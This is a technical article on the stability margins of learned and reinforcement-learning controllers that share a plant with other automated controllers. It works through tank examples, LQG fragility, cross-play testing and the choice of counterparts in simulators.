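# Stability margins of learned controllers that share a plant with other automated systems

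## Feedback loops, stability margins and learned policies

A stability margin is the amount of extra gain, phase lag or delay that a feedback loop can take before it becomes unstable. Engineers who design controllers for aircraft or power converters leave such a margin because real equipment never quite matches the model they worked from. A learned controller has a margin only by chance, unless someone trained it to have one or proved that it does. It also usually shares its plant (the physical or technical system under control) with other automated controllers. For example, a solar inverter with a learned controller feeds a grid on which thousands of other inverters also act. These other controllers can use up its margin even if its own code doesn't change.

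### How a loop goes unstable

Åström and Murray define feedback in *Feedback Systems* (2008) as a connection of dynamical systems in which each influences the other. One of their examples is the centrifugal governor on a steam engine. When the engine speeds up, spinning balls swing outwards and a linkage closes the throttle. The engine then slows, the balls fall back and the throttle reopens. This keeps the speed roughly constant whatever load the engine drives, and nobody has to know the load in advance. But feedback can also create oscillation, or even runaway, in a system that had neither.

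Lag is the usual cause of oscillation in a feedback loop. If an engineer cuts the loop at one point and feeds in a steady sine wave, the wave that comes back has the same frequency but a different size and timing. The ratio of the sizes is the loop gain, and the shift in timing, in degrees of a cycle, is the phase. The complex number L(iω) combines the two for each frequency ω. The controller pushes against the error, so a wave that returns promptly acts as a correction. But the sensor, the computation and the plant all take time. If together they delay the wave by half a cycle (180 degrees), the controller's push adds to the error. When the loop gain at that frequency is exactly one, the oscillation sustains itself, which is the condition L(iω) = −1. A smaller gain lets it die away, and a larger one usually makes it grow.

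A wave that comes back half a cycle late and larger does not always keep growing. Åström and Murray give an example of a stable closed loop in which a wave at 2 radians per second comes back half a cycle late and twelve times as large. Reducing the gain destabilises this loop. The general stability test, which Harry Nyquist published in 1932, depends on how the curve of L(iω) winds around the point −1. For the simpler loops below, tracing the wave gives the right answer.

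### Gain, phase and delay margin

The crossover frequency is the frequency at which the loop gain equals one. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop gain can change before the loop becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra phase lag at the crossover frequency that makes the loop unstable, and the delay margin is the extra time delay that does the same. A pure delay of τ seconds adds ωτ radians of lag at a frequency of ω radians per second without changing the signal's amplitude, so in a simple loop the delay margin is the phase margin in radians divided by the crossover frequency. MathWorks' *Assessing Gain and Phase Margins*, a worked example for the company's control software, lists a loop with a phase margin of 68.1 degrees (1.19 radians) at 7.08 radians per second, so its delay margin is 1.19/7.08 = 0.168 seconds.

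These margins tend to shrink together. In another MathWorks loop, doubling the gain cuts the phase margin from about 45 degrees to 8.6 degrees, and the response rings for a long time after every disturbance. Higher gain moves the crossover to a higher frequency, where this plant has more phase lag and each millisecond of delay adds more.

The simplest useful case is a plant that integrates its input. Think of a tank whose level rises at a rate proportional to the net inflow. Let x be the error in the level and u the inflow that the controller commands, so that dx/dt = u, and let the controller apply u = −kx with a gain of k = 2 per second. An integrator holds every sine wave back by a quarter of a cycle and divides its size by ω, so the loop gain is 2/ω. That gives:

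- a crossover frequency of 2 radians per second;
- a phase margin of 180 − 90 = 90 degrees;
- an infinite gain margin, since the lag never reaches 180 degrees;
- a delay margin of (π/2)/2 = 0.785 seconds.

The delay figure is exact. Haskovec (2020), in *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay*, gives the same equation for a gain of one. The error decays smoothly for delays up to 1/e, oscillates but still decays between 1/e and π/2, and grows without limit beyond π/2. Rescaling time for a gain of 2 puts those boundaries at 0.184 and 0.785 seconds. The tank therefore starts to overshoot at less than a quarter of the delay margin, which gives anyone watching the level a useful warning.

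The infinite gain margin is less reliable. The course notes *Stability margins* describe a first-order loop that no amount of gain can destabilise, although enough added lag can. In the tank, a delay of 0.2 seconds reduces the gain margin from infinity to 3.9.

### Disk margin

Gain margin and phase margin each measure tolerance to one kind of error while assuming the other is absent, but real modelling errors disturb gain and phase at once. In *An Introduction to Disk Margins*, Seiler, Packard and Gahinet (2020) show a loop with a phase margin of 45 degrees and a tolerance for gain factors from 0.2 to 2.1, both respectable by textbook standards. Its Nyquist curve nevertheless passes so close to −1 that a small simultaneous change in gain and phase makes the loop unstable. They remark that designers working by hand seldom produced such loops, because their controllers had too few adjustable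 parameters. An optimiser searching over a rich class of controllers, such as neural networks, which are among the richest in use, can improve both classical margins while making the combined one worse.

The disk margin is a single number, a, that covers the combined case. Multiply the loop by a complex factor f = (2 + δ)/(2 − δ), where δ is any complex number smaller in size than a. The symmetric disk margin is the largest a for which the loop stays stable under every such factor. It equals the smallest value, over all frequencies, of 2|1 + L|/|1 − L|, so it falls towards zero as L approaches −1. From a follow two guarantees:

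- with the phase unchanged, the loop stays stable for any gain factor between (2 − a)/(2 + a) and (2 + a)/(2 − a);
- with the gain unchanged, it stays stable for any phase change smaller than 2 arctan(a/2).

Seiler and colleagues compute the disk margin of a loop with a classical gain margin of 3.6 and a phase margin of 29.1 degrees. The disk margin is 0.46, which guarantees stability only for gain changes up to a factor of 1.59 or phase changes up to about 26 degrees. These limits are lower than the classical margins because the same disk also has to cover simultaneous changes in gain and phase. The tank without delay has a disk margin of 2, so it stays stable under any increase in gain or any phase change of less than 90 degrees.

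### A second controller on the same plant

Now suppose that someone installs a second controller on the tank. It has the same gain of 2 per second and receives the same measurement, τ seconds late. The plant adds up the two commands:

dx/dt = −2x(t − τ) − 2x(t − τ) = −4x(t − τ)

With both controllers running, the crossover frequency doubles to 4 radians per second and the delay margin halves to (π/2)/4 = 0.393 seconds, although neither controller has changed. An engineer who tested either one alone would have correctly reported a margin of 0.785 seconds, but that figure would no longer apply once the other was in service.

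The loss of stability margin is easier to see when the loop already has some delay. The table gives the margins that remain as identical controllers join one by one, with every measurement arriving 0.2 seconds late.

| Controllers | Crossover (rad/s) | Phase margin | Gain margin | Further delay before instability | Disk margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 67° | 3.9 | 0.585 s | 1.03 |
| 2 | 4 | 44° | 2.0 | 0.193 s | 0.55 |
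| 3 | 6 | 21° | 1.3 | 0.062 s | 0.22 |
| 4 | 8 | unstable | unstable | unstable | unstable |

Åström and Murray call a phase margin of 30 to 60 degrees reasonable. Two controllers together are within that range and three are below it, although each is a copy of a controller that had more than enough margin on its own. In this plant, the gain margin of 3.9 is also the limit on the number of identical controllers that can share the tank, so the system is stable with three and unstable with four.

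A stability margin is therefore a property of the whole loop, not of one controller. Testing each controller in turn with the others running does not measure the whole loop's margin. If the measurement to only one of the two tank controllers is delayed, the level stays stable however long the delay, because the undelayed controller keeps the gain around the delayed path below one at every frequency above zero. Each controller has an infinite delay margin when tested this way, but delaying both measurements by 0.4 seconds makes the level unstable.

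Seiler and colleagues give a sharper case, a simplified spinning satellite with two control inputs. Open either loop while the other stays closed and it behaves exactly like an integrator, with infinite gain margin, 90 degrees of phase margin and a disk margin of 2. Yet lowering the gain at one input by 10% and raising it at the other by 10% makes the satellite unstable. A little algebra on their model shows why. If δ₁ and δ₂ are the fractional changes in the two gains, stability requires

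1 + δ₁ + δ₂ + 101 δ₁δ₂ > 0

If only one gain changes, the large product term is zero. If both change by a tenth in opposite directions, the sum is 1 − 1.01 = −0.01. When Seiler and colleagues let both inputs vary independently, the disk margin drops from 2 to about 0.1.

Controllers can also reduce each other's stability margins without acting on the same variable. Olfati-Saber, Fax and Murray (2007), in *Consensus and Cooperation in Networked Multi-Agent Systems*, analyse a network of integrators, each of which moves towards its neighbours' values using comparisons that are τ seconds old. The group settles on a common value if and only if τ is below π/(2λ), where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that records which members are connected. With unit gains, twenty members in a ring have λ = 4 and tolerate delays of up to 0.393 seconds. If one of the twenty is instead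 a hub connected to all the others, λ rises to 20 and the limit falls to 0.079 seconds. Every member follows the same rule in both layouts, so the fivefold difference comes only from the connections. Olfati-Saber and colleagues therefore warn against designing networks with highly connected nodes, at least for reaching agreement.

### Neural policies and how reward trains them

A policy is the function that turns measurements into control actions. In the tank, it is multiplication by −2. In a neural policy, the function is a network. Each layer forms weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues (2022) explain in *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that a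 ReLU network divides the space of possible measurements into regions, according to which units have positive outputs. Inside each region, the action is a linear function of the measurements plus a constant. They trained networks of 32 to 192 units on four simulated locomotion tasks and found that the density of regions along a movement grows mainly in proportion to the number of units.

Reinforcement learning is one way to find the weights. An engineer writes a reward, a number that scores each moment of operation, for instance by subtracting points for error and control effort. The policy then runs many times, normally in a simulator, while an algorithm adjusts the weights to make actions that led to higher total rewards more likely. The algorithm maximises the expected value of this total, in which later rewards count for less. The total includes a stability margin only if the engineer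 adds one to the reward. Cohan and colleagues trained each policy for two million simulated time steps using proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy.

A learned policy differs from a tuned linear controller first in that its gain varies with the state. Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe (2026), in *Training Dynamics and Induced Preconditioning of ReLU Policy Gradient for Scalar LQR*, analyse a policy close to the smallest possible neural one, a single-layer ReLU network without added constants on a plant with one state. However many units it has, it reduces to two gains, one for positive errors and one for negative. If such a policy controls the tank with gains of 2 and 5, linear analysis gives a delay margin of 0.785 seconds for the first gain and 0.314 seconds for the second. When the level oscillates through zero error, the gain switches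 every half cycle, and either margin may not apply. This variation is often the reason for using a network. In *End-to-end QP-based policies* (2026), a policy equivalent to a single-layer ReLU network swings a pendulum on a cart up from hanging, which requires different feedback laws in different regions. But a margin computed at one operating point holds only near that point, and a certificate (a computer-checkable proof, here of stability) has to cover every region the state can reach.

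A learned policy is also sampled, meaning that it takes a measurement, computes an action and holds that action until the next clock tick. Most modern linear controllers do the same, though a large network may need longer between ticks. Holding the action reduces the stability margin even when the loop has no other delay. If the tank's controller acts every h seconds, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 2h, so the loop is unstable once h exceeds one second. With two such controllers on the same clock, the limit is half a second.

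Some learned controllers are frozen before they go into service, while others keep learning. A frozen policy has fixed weights and always responds to the same measurement with the same action, so a measured stability margin stays valid as long as the plant and the counterparts do not change. A policy that keeps learning changes its own gains while it runs. Rodriguez-Gil and Uribe prove that if training starts from a stabilising controller, with a wide enough network and small enough steps, then with high probability every controller along the way is stable. Their plant has one state, an exactly known model, no delay and no counterpart. The tank example shows why the absence of a counterpart matters. With measurements 0.2 seconds late, a controller alone on the plant could go from a gain of 2 to a gain of 6 through learning and remain stable. Beside a frozen counterpart with a gain of 2, the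 same update raises the total gain to 8, and the level oscillates with growing amplitude.

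## Setting the margin requirement, and why maximising reward does not meet it

Before anyone trains a policy, an engineer has to decide how much margin the finished loop must keep. Flight control already has written requirements. A NASA analysis by Grauer (2025), *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, gives the typical requirement as 6 decibels (dB) of gain margin (a factor of two) in either direction and 45 degrees of phase margin.

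### Customary numbers

The US military specification MIL-F-9490D sets gain and phase margins that depend on the frequency of the motion at risk of instability. *Background Information and User Guide for MIL-F-9490D* (Townsend and Raymond, 1975) lists 4.5 dB and 30 degrees for motions slower than 0.06 hertz, 6 dB and 45 degrees from there up to the first frequency at which the airframe flexes, and 8 dB and 60 degrees above that. The margins rise because models and tests are less accurate at higher frequencies. They fall within the range that earlier successful aircraft programmes had used, and were not derived from theory. EverySpec, an online library of specifications, lists the standard SAE AS94900 as the successor to MIL-F-9490D.

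For airliners, the structural vibration rule in the US *Code of Federal Regulations* requires a "proper margin of stability" but doesn't specify it in decibels or degrees. The FAA's *Aeroelastic Stability Substantiation of Transport Category Airplanes* (2024) recommends a gain margin of at least 6 dB and, separately, a phase margin of at least 60 degrees. These figures are guidance, and a manufacturer can justify other criteria.

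When its measurements arrive 0.2 seconds late, the tank meets the 6 dB and 45 degree rule with one controller and narrowly fails it with two.

### One loop at a time, or all loops together

Both aviation documents apply their margins to one loop at a time. The military specification varies the gain or phase in one path and holds every other path at its nominal value. The FAA asks manufacturers to cover all normal combinations of autopilot, yaw damper and other automatic systems, and to analyse failures that significantly change gain or phase. This covers other systems being on or off, but not gain or phase drifting in several loops at once.

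Lehtomaki, Sandell and Athans (1980), in *Robustness Results in LQG Based Multivariable Control Designs*, point out that such drift is normal in flight, because a change in speed or altitude makes all of an aircraft's control surfaces more or less effective at once. The spinning satellite showed that single-loop tests can miss simultaneous gain changes, and the paper shows that these tests can also miss stray coupling between loops. Its example has two stable loops in which the second input also pushes on the first state, with strength b. Whatever b is, the Nyquist plot for the whole system suggests an infinite gain margin and 106 degrees of phase margin, and even changing both loop gains at once would reveal no problem. But if the real plant also has a stray path of strength ε from the first input to the second state, a short calculation shows that the system becomes unstable once bε exceeds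 4. If b is 1,000, a stray path of just over 0.004 is enough.

The remedy is to measure how close the whole system comes to instability. For a single loop, this is the smallest distance α between L(iω) and −1. For several loops, Lehtomaki and colleagues use the smallest singular value of the matrix I + L(iω), which is the least that the matrix can stretch any input. If this never falls below α, for some α no greater than 1, the system stays stable when

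- the gains in all loops change at once, each by any factor between 1/(1 + α) and 1/(1 − α), or
- the phases in all loops change at once, each by less than arccos(1 − α²/2).

The system also tolerates stray coupling from one group of loops into another if the coupling's gain is below α. An engineer who wants 6 dB of upward gain margin in every loop at once can require α = 0.5, which also guarantees 29 degrees of phase margin. For single loops in other aerospace applications, Grauer reports recommended values between 0.5 and 0.75.

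### Changes in the counterparts

A customary number is only a starting point, since it comes from aircraft, not the plant in question. The military specification also allows a contractor, with approval, to work out the margin from the changes the loop will undergo in service. Townsend and Raymond list modelling errors, manufacturing tolerances, wear and maintenance mistakes as sources of variation. They also warn that minor modifications, each harmless on its own, can add up over several years to a significant loss of margin. The contractor chooses how unlikely a variation must be before the design can ignore it, but the resulting margins can't be less than half the tabulated ones.

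On a shared plant, the list has to include the counterparts. The table starts from a learned controller and one counterpart on the tank, each with a gain of 2 per second and measurements that arrive 0.2 seconds late.

| Change | Total gain (per second) | Delay | Phase margin | Gain margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 0.20 s | 44° | 5.9 dB |
| Counterpart switched off | 2 | 0.20 s | 67° | 11.9 dB |
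| Counterpart's gain raised by 25% | 4.5 | 0.20 s | 38° | 4.8 dB |
| All measurements 0.05 s later | 4 | 0.25 s | 33° | 3.9 dB |
| One identical unit added | 6 | 0.20 s | 21° | 2.3 dB |
| Last three changes together | 6.5 | 0.25 s | unstable | unstable |

The tank is stable only if the total gain times the delay is below π/2, so a delay of 0.25 seconds limits the total gain to 6.28. The retuned counterpart and the new unit use 4.5 of that, which leaves less than 1.78 for the learned controller. Requiring a 6 dB gain margin would lower the limit to about 3.1. The other two controllers already exceed that, so no amount of training could meet the requirement. The plant's operator would have to limit the delay or the number of new units.

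Switching off a counterpart helps the tank, but it can be the worst change on a plant that is unstable without control, because too little gain also makes that loop unstable. One of Grauer's models of the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings, tolerates a gain increase of 6.4 dB but a decrease of only 4.3 dB. If two controllers shared the stabilising work equally in that loop, losing one would halve the gain, a drop of 6 dB, which is more than the model tolerates.

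### Optimal feedback of the full state

Optimising a controller's performance can also give it a good margin, as in the classical case of the linear-quadratic (LQ) regulator. This regulator controls a linear plant and measures the full state, meaning every variable that affects the plant's future. It applies a fixed set of gains to the state, chosen to minimise a running total of squared errors and squared control effort.

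*Gain and phase margin for multiloop LQG regulators* (Safonov and Athans, 1977) showed that the loop with these regulators stays stable when the gain in each control input falls to one half of its nominal value or rises by any amount, or when the phase in each input shifts by up to 60 degrees. In a single loop, this is because optimality keeps L(iω) at a distance of at least 1 from the point −1 at every frequency. Setting α = 1 in the formulas above gives exactly these margins.

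The guarantee has conditions. Bernhardsson and Åström state it in *Control System Design* for costs without cross terms between state and control. With several inputs, the margins also depend on the form of the control penalty, and Lehtomaki and colleagues report an example of an LQ regulator with vanishingly small gain margins. *Guaranteed Robustness Properties of Multivariable, Nonlinear, Stochastic Optimal Regulators* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1983) extends the margins to nonlinear plants, provided that the controller measures every state, the control enters linearly and its penalty is quadratic.

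Sampling weakens the guarantee. Postlethwaite (2000) notes that the margins of a sampled regulator approach the continuous ones only as the sampling rate rises. The tank's gain of 2 is optimal for a suitable cost, but if the controller acts every h seconds, the gain can rise only by a factor of 1/h before the loop becomes unstable, even without delay. That factor is 10 when h is 0.1 and 4 when h is 0.25.

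### Doyle's example

Most controllers can't measure the full state. The classical solution adds a Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy measurements with the smallest mean squared error, and applies the LQ gains to the estimate. For linear plants with Gaussian noise, this combination, called LQG, minimises the expected cost. *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) shows that LQG guarantees no stability margin.

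Doyle's proof is an example with two states and one measurement:

dx₁/dt = x₁ + x₂ + w  
dx₂/dt = x₂ + u + w  
y = x₁ + v

Here u is the control, y is the measurement, and w and v are white noise with intensities σ and 1. The controller minimises the expected value of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal control applies a gain f = 2 + √(4 + q) to both state estimates, and the filter applies a gain d = 2 + √(4 + σ) to its error in predicting y.

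Now multiply the control signal by a factor m that the filter doesn't know about. Stability depends on a fourth-degree polynomial, and m appears only in its last two coefficients:

- linear term: d + f − 4 + 2(m − 1)df
- constant term: 1 + (1 − m)df

The linear and constant terms must both be positive. With q = σ = 60, both gains equal 10. The linear term becomes 16 + 200(m − 1), which requires m > 0.92, and the constant term becomes 1 − 100(m − 1), which requires m < 1.01. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and a complete stability test raises the lower limit to 0.93. A counterpart that adds 2% to the loop gain would make this optimal controller unstable.

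With both states measured, the same feedback gain of 10 works for any m above 0.2, so the fragility comes from having to estimate the state. Tuning q and σ doesn't remove it. Even as q and σ approach zero, the two conditions limit m to between 0.875 and 1.0625. Larger values narrow this range, although designers at the time often thought increasing them made a controller less sensitive.

The loop with the filter tolerates an extra 0.30 seconds of delay, while the full-state loop tolerates only 0.14 seconds because its crossover frequency is about seven times higher. Someone who tested only for delay would therefore prefer the controller with the filter, even though it fails at a 1% gain increase. The full-state loop's guaranteed phase margin of 60 degrees doesn't guarantee any particular delay margin.

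Doyle's example is extreme. In a 2016 course example from UC Berkeley, an LQG loop has a gain margin of 9.5 dB and a phase margin of 33 degrees, compared with a phase margin of 65.5 degrees for full-state feedback. That is a real loss, but many engineers could accept it. Doyle drew the practical lesson that designers have to test the margins of each design.

### What carries over to reinforcement learning

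Reinforcement learning, like LQG, usually optimises an expected total using measurements that leave out part of the state. Suppose an engineer uses Doyle's plant as the simulator and the negative of Doyle's cost function as the reward, with a short time step and almost no discounting. No policy can do better than the LQG controller, so a perfectly trained network with memory would reproduce that controller's response and its 1% margin. A better algorithm would only reach the same result more reliably. Every training run has m = 1, so the reward contains no information about how the controller behaves at m = 1.02.

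The analogy does not hold where training differs from this idealised problem. Noise can add robustness, depending on where it enters. In Doyle's plant, w disturbs both states equally, and raising its intensity from 60 to 10,000 shrinks the upper gain margin from 1% to 0.1%. If w enters only alongside the control signal, the same increase widens the permitted range of m from about 0.69 to 1.13 to about 0.40 to 1.62. Control engineers use this effect deliberately and call it loop transfer recovery. The random exploration that many learning algorithms add to their actions enters at the same place, so it may have a similar effect, provided that the policy can't observe the added noise.

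Domain randomization changes the problem more directly by redrawing m for each simulator run. Policies that become unstable within the chosen range receive very poor rewards, so training tends to select against them. The reward does not protect the loop outside that range, and the extra robustness usually reduces performance somewhat at m = 1.

### A limit for every linear loop

Some requirements are out of reach for any controller. Feedback multiplies the effect of a disturbance at frequency ω by the sensitivity |S(iω)| = 1/|1 + L(iω)|. A value below one means that feedback helps, and a large value means that L passes close to −1. Hendrik Bode's sensitivity integral fixes the total:

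∫₀^∞ ln|S(iω)| dω = π × (sum of the real parts of the loop's unstable poles)

Without control, an unstable pole at p makes a deviation grow like e^(pt). If the loop has no unstable poles, the integral is zero, so any improvement at some frequencies requires an equal deterioration at others. Unstable poles make the integral positive, so the deterioration must exceed the improvement.

This law does not apply to the ideal LQ regulator, whose sensitivity never exceeds one. The integral holds only for loops whose gain eventually falls faster than 1/ω, and the gain of an ideal full-state loop does not fall that fast. Lehtomaki and colleagues point out that the gain of a physical system always does, so no real loop can keep the full LQ guarantee, even with every state measured.

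In theory, a designer could spread the deterioration thinly over an unlimited range of frequencies. Stein (2003), in *Respect the Unstable*, explains why hardware rules this out. Above some frequency Ωₐ, which he calls the available bandwidth, the plant no longer follows its model closely enough for anyone to shape the loop. If the controller must perform well up to a frequency Ω₁, the smallest possible peak in sensitivity is roughly

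M = exp[(πp + Ω₁)/Ωₐ]

For the X-29, Stein takes p = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40 radians per second, which gives M = 1.73. The best phase margin he obtains from a loop of this shape is 35 degrees, but the specification required 45. Several design teams argued for a long time over who was at fault before accepting that the requirement could not be met, and the aircraft flew under a special exemption.

Grauer checked this account against detailed models of the aircraft. The two most unstable models have phase margins of about 35 degrees, consistent with Stein's estimate. But the available bandwidth of 40 radians per second came mainly from the interaction between the actuators and the control law, not from the airframe's flexibility or the computer's sampling rate as Stein had thought, so it depends partly on the controller. When Grauer applied the method to the X-59, a newer supersonic aircraft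 whose robustness requirements NASA had also lowered, he found it too imprecise to set exact limits, so it is better used as an early warning.

The integral still applies to a neural policy near an operating point, where the policy's response to small errors is approximately linear. Counterparts can tighten the limit further, because the model has to predict their behaviour too. If an unfamiliar counterpart made the X-29's response unpredictable above 20 radians per second instead of 40, the formula would give a peak of 2.98, which guarantees only 19 degrees of phase margin. Stein's rule of thumb, which an engineer can check before training starts, is that the available bandwidth should be at least ten times the unstable pole.

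## Choosing the simulator and the counterparts to train beside

Most training takes place in a simulator, so whoever builds the simulator also chooses which counterparts the policy trains beside. A simulator can reproduce the plant very well and still misrepresent the other controllers on it. Such errors are one source of the sim-to-real gap, the loss of performance or stability when a policy leaves the simulator. They are hard to notice during training because a policy can work well with the counterparts it trained beside and fail with others.

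### How a policy comes to depend on a counterpart

A learning algorithm works from measurements, actions and rewards. All of these reflect the combined response of the plant and the counterparts, with nothing to show how much each contributed. Take the tank again. The learned controller has a gain of 2 per second and receives its measurements τ seconds late, while a counterpart with gain k₂ responds to the level without delay:

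dx/dt = −k₂x(t) − 2x(t − τ)

A tank with no counterpart and a leak that grows with the level would have the same equation, so the algorithm can't distinguish the plant's own damping from damping that a counterpart supplies.

The loop is on the edge of instability when it can sustain a steady oscillation at some frequency ω. That requires ω² + k₂² = 4 and cos(ωτ) = −k₂/2, so for k₂ below 2 the largest tolerable delay is

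τ = arccos(−k₂/2) / √(4 − k₂²)

| Counterpart's gain k₂ (per second) | Delay at which the loop becomes unstable |
|---|---|
| 2 | none (stable for any delay) |
| 1 | 1.21 s |
| 0.64 | 1.00 s |
| 0 (switched off) | 0.785 s |

Suppose the policy was trained with a 1-second delay beside a counterpart with k₂ = 2. The loop was stable in every training run, and it stays stable if the counterpart loses half its gain. But if someone switches the counterpart off, the level starts to oscillate with a period of about 3.8 seconds, and each cycle is 1.9 times as large as the one before.

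Training can easily arrive at a gain that is stable only while the counterpart is running. A constant unmeasured outflow d leaves a steady error of d/(k₁ + k₂), where k₁ is the learned controller's gain and k₂ is the counterpart's, so a reward for small errors favours a high k₁. With a delay of 1 second, the learned controller alone is unstable above a gain of 1.57. The counterpart raises that limit to 3.04, and the reward does not discourage gains between the two limits.

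The same thing can happen when both controllers learn together. Suppose each receives its measurements 0.3 seconds late. Only the sum of their gains affects the level, so a reward based on the level is the same whether the gains are 3 and 1 or 1 and 3. One training run may end with the first split and another with the second. Both pairs have a total gain of 4, below the limit of 5.24. But if an operator installs the high-gain controller from each run, the total is 6 and the tank is unstable.

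### Cross-play tests

Mixing controllers from separate training runs in this way is called cross-play. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) used it in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* to measure how much policies depend on their training partners. They repeated the same training with different random seeds, then paired player 1 from each run with player 2 from every run. The proportional loss is (D − O)/D, where D is the average reward of pairs that trained together and O is the average reward of pairs that did not.

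In a two-player game of laser tag, the loss was 34% on a small map and 72% on a larger one where each player could see less of the other. It was only 0.3% in a game about gathering apples and 2% in one about walking to a destination. Lanctot and colleagues presume that these last two games needed no coordination. Dependence on a partner is therefore not inevitable, but it is reasonable to expect in controllers on a shared plant, because their commands add together.

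Agents trained by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself, can lose nearly all of their performance with unfamiliar partners. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained twelve agents this way on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and rely on hints from each other. The agents scored 23.97 out of 25 with their own copies but 2.52 with each other, because they had settled on private codes. One used a colour hint to mean "discard your first card", and its new partner treated the same hint as an instruction to play the second.

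Khoshnazar, Degany and colleagues (2026), in *When Will You Hand It Over?*, studied a case closer to control, where the private convention concerned timing. They trained a simulated humanoid robot to take a parcel from a learned partner. In two training runs, the robot completed 95% and 90% of handovers with its own partner but only 31% with scripted partners it had never encountered. To find the cause, they changed one property of the learned partner at a time. Removing its small corrections of position or tilt made almost no difference, but delaying its start by one second cut success to 6% in one run and 34% in the other. The robot had learned to reach for where the parcel would be at a fixed moment, and when the partner was late, the robot's hand arrived there already partly closed.

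The score engineers usually watch during training does not reveal this problem. Singh (2026), in *Territory Paint Wars*, trained two agents against each other in a simple board game. Between 8,000 and 12,000 episodes, one agent's win rate against an opponent that moved at random fell from 73.5% to 21.6%. Its win rate against its training partner stayed near 50% because the two had adapted to each other. Replacing the partner with a random player in 20% of episodes gave an average win rate of 77.1% over ten runs. The collapse was observed in a single run, so its size is uncertain, but checking against a fixed outside opponent takes little effort.

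People are more forgiving counterparts than machines. In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained agents to share a kitchen in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, some through self-play and others with a model of human play. In one layout, the self-play agents used only one of two pots and waited for soup from it while their human partner filled the other. In another, they had usually learned to move with traffic in one direction, and they kept colliding with people walking the other way until those people gave way. In a test with 60 people, the agents trained with a model of human play did better than the self-play agents in three of five layouts and about as well as the best of them in the other two. The advantage was smaller than in tests with simulated humans, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that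 people learned to work around the self-play agents, which a counterpart with fixed settings can't do.

Cross-play between seeds is easy to run, but a counterpart on a real plant usually comes from another company with its own code. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, tested whether differences in implementation matter. They wrote 22 versions of Other-Play, a training method that Hu and colleagues designed to prevent private conventions, and trained eight seeds of each. The versions differed in their networks, learning-rate schedules and other details. Half played too poorly with their own partners to be worth testing. The other eleven averaged 4.89 with partners from the same version and 4.85 with partners from other versions, not a meaningful difference. The test covered only one game, and ordinary self-play may be less consistent. Hu and colleagues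 report that a published self-play agent for Hanabi scored 20.99 with partners that differed only in seed, whereas agents of a similar type with varied network designs averaged 17.65 with each other.

On a shared plant, an engineer can arrange the same test as a table. Each row is a learned controller from a separate training run, and each column is a different set of counterparts. Some columns use older versions or other makes, and one has everything else switched off. The entries should be stability margins, because reward can stay high until a loop is close to instability. The experiments above show how strongly policies can depend on their partners, but none measured a margin, so they don't show how much margin a particular plant would lose.

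### Recorded counterparts and fitted models

The simplest way to include a counterpart in a simulator is to replay a recording of it. A recording can't respond to the learned controller, so it acts as a disturbance and not as part of the feedback loop. Two tank controllers, each with a gain of 2 and a delay of 0.4 seconds, are unstable together, but if the simulator replays one controller's old commands, the other is effectively alone on the tank and appears safe. Replay can also make a stable pair look unstable, as it would for the policy that depended on a prompt counterpart at a delay of 1 second.

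*CoPark* (2026) compares the options for a car-parking policy:

| Other vehicles | Successful parking | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule that reacts to traffic | 84.7% | 4.1% |
| Replay of recorded movements | 79.7% | 6.0% |
| Copies of the parking policy | 80.4% | 3.6% |

Collisions are most frequent with recorded vehicles, which can't brake or swerve for the learned car. They are least frequent with copies of the policy, but the copies compete for aisle space, so fewer cars reach their slots. The differences are modest, and low-speed parking depends less on fast feedback than a voltage or frequency loop does. Replay is unsuitable for stability work, however small its effect on average scores, because recorded counterparts don't respond to the controller.

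Simulating a reactive counterpart requires a model, which the engineer often has to fit to data from a running plant. The fit can be misleading if other loops are active during the experiment. Suppose an engineer injects a random flow into the tank, records the level and fits dx/dt to the level and the injected flow. If a counterpart with a gain of 2 is running, the fit gives a coefficient of −2 on the level. This model describes a leaky tank and predicts new data very well until someone retunes the counterpart. Logging the counterpart's flow doesn't help, because that flow is always −2 times the level and the fit can't separate it from a leak. The engineer has to switch the counterpart off, change its gain or move its set point independently during the experiment.

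Vendors may supply a counterpart only as a compiled model that an engineer can run but not read. Such a model is better than a recording because it reacts to the learned controller, but it represents only one version with one set of settings. If the vendor doesn't expose those settings, the engineer can still vary the gain and delay applied to the model's output. This covers some of the differences between the model and the installed equipment, but it can't reproduce a mode switch that the vendor left out.

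An inaccurate model of a counterpart can be worse than a crude one. Carroll and colleagues gave a planning algorithm the exact model of its simulated human partner, and its score improved. When they gave it a slightly different model, fitted to other recordings of people, the planner got stuck in loops and sometimes did much worse than a planner that assumed a near-optimal partner. The reinforcement learning agents performed better under the same mismatch, but they lost their advantage with real people in the two layouts where the human model was poorest.

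### Populations and self-play

A policy trained beside a single counterpart model can still specialise to it, however good the model is. One remedy is to train beside a population of counterparts. In the laser-tag game, Lanctot and colleagues trained each new policy against a mixture of other policies, which cut the cross-play loss from 34% to 5.5% on the small map and from 72% to 15% on the larger one. However, the policies earned about 7% less reward when they played with the partners they had trained with. In the walking game, where there was hardly any cross-play loss to begin with, the same method lowered that reward by 17%.

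The members of a training population must behave differently from one another, and a large population doesn't guarantee that. The handover robot trained beside up to eight earlier versions of its partner and still failed with partners it hadn't trained with. Khoshnazar and colleagues found that every version had the same timing, because the partner shared the robot's reward and any wait would have reduced it. Hu and colleagues also tried training a population of Hanabi agents but didn't get good results in cross-play.

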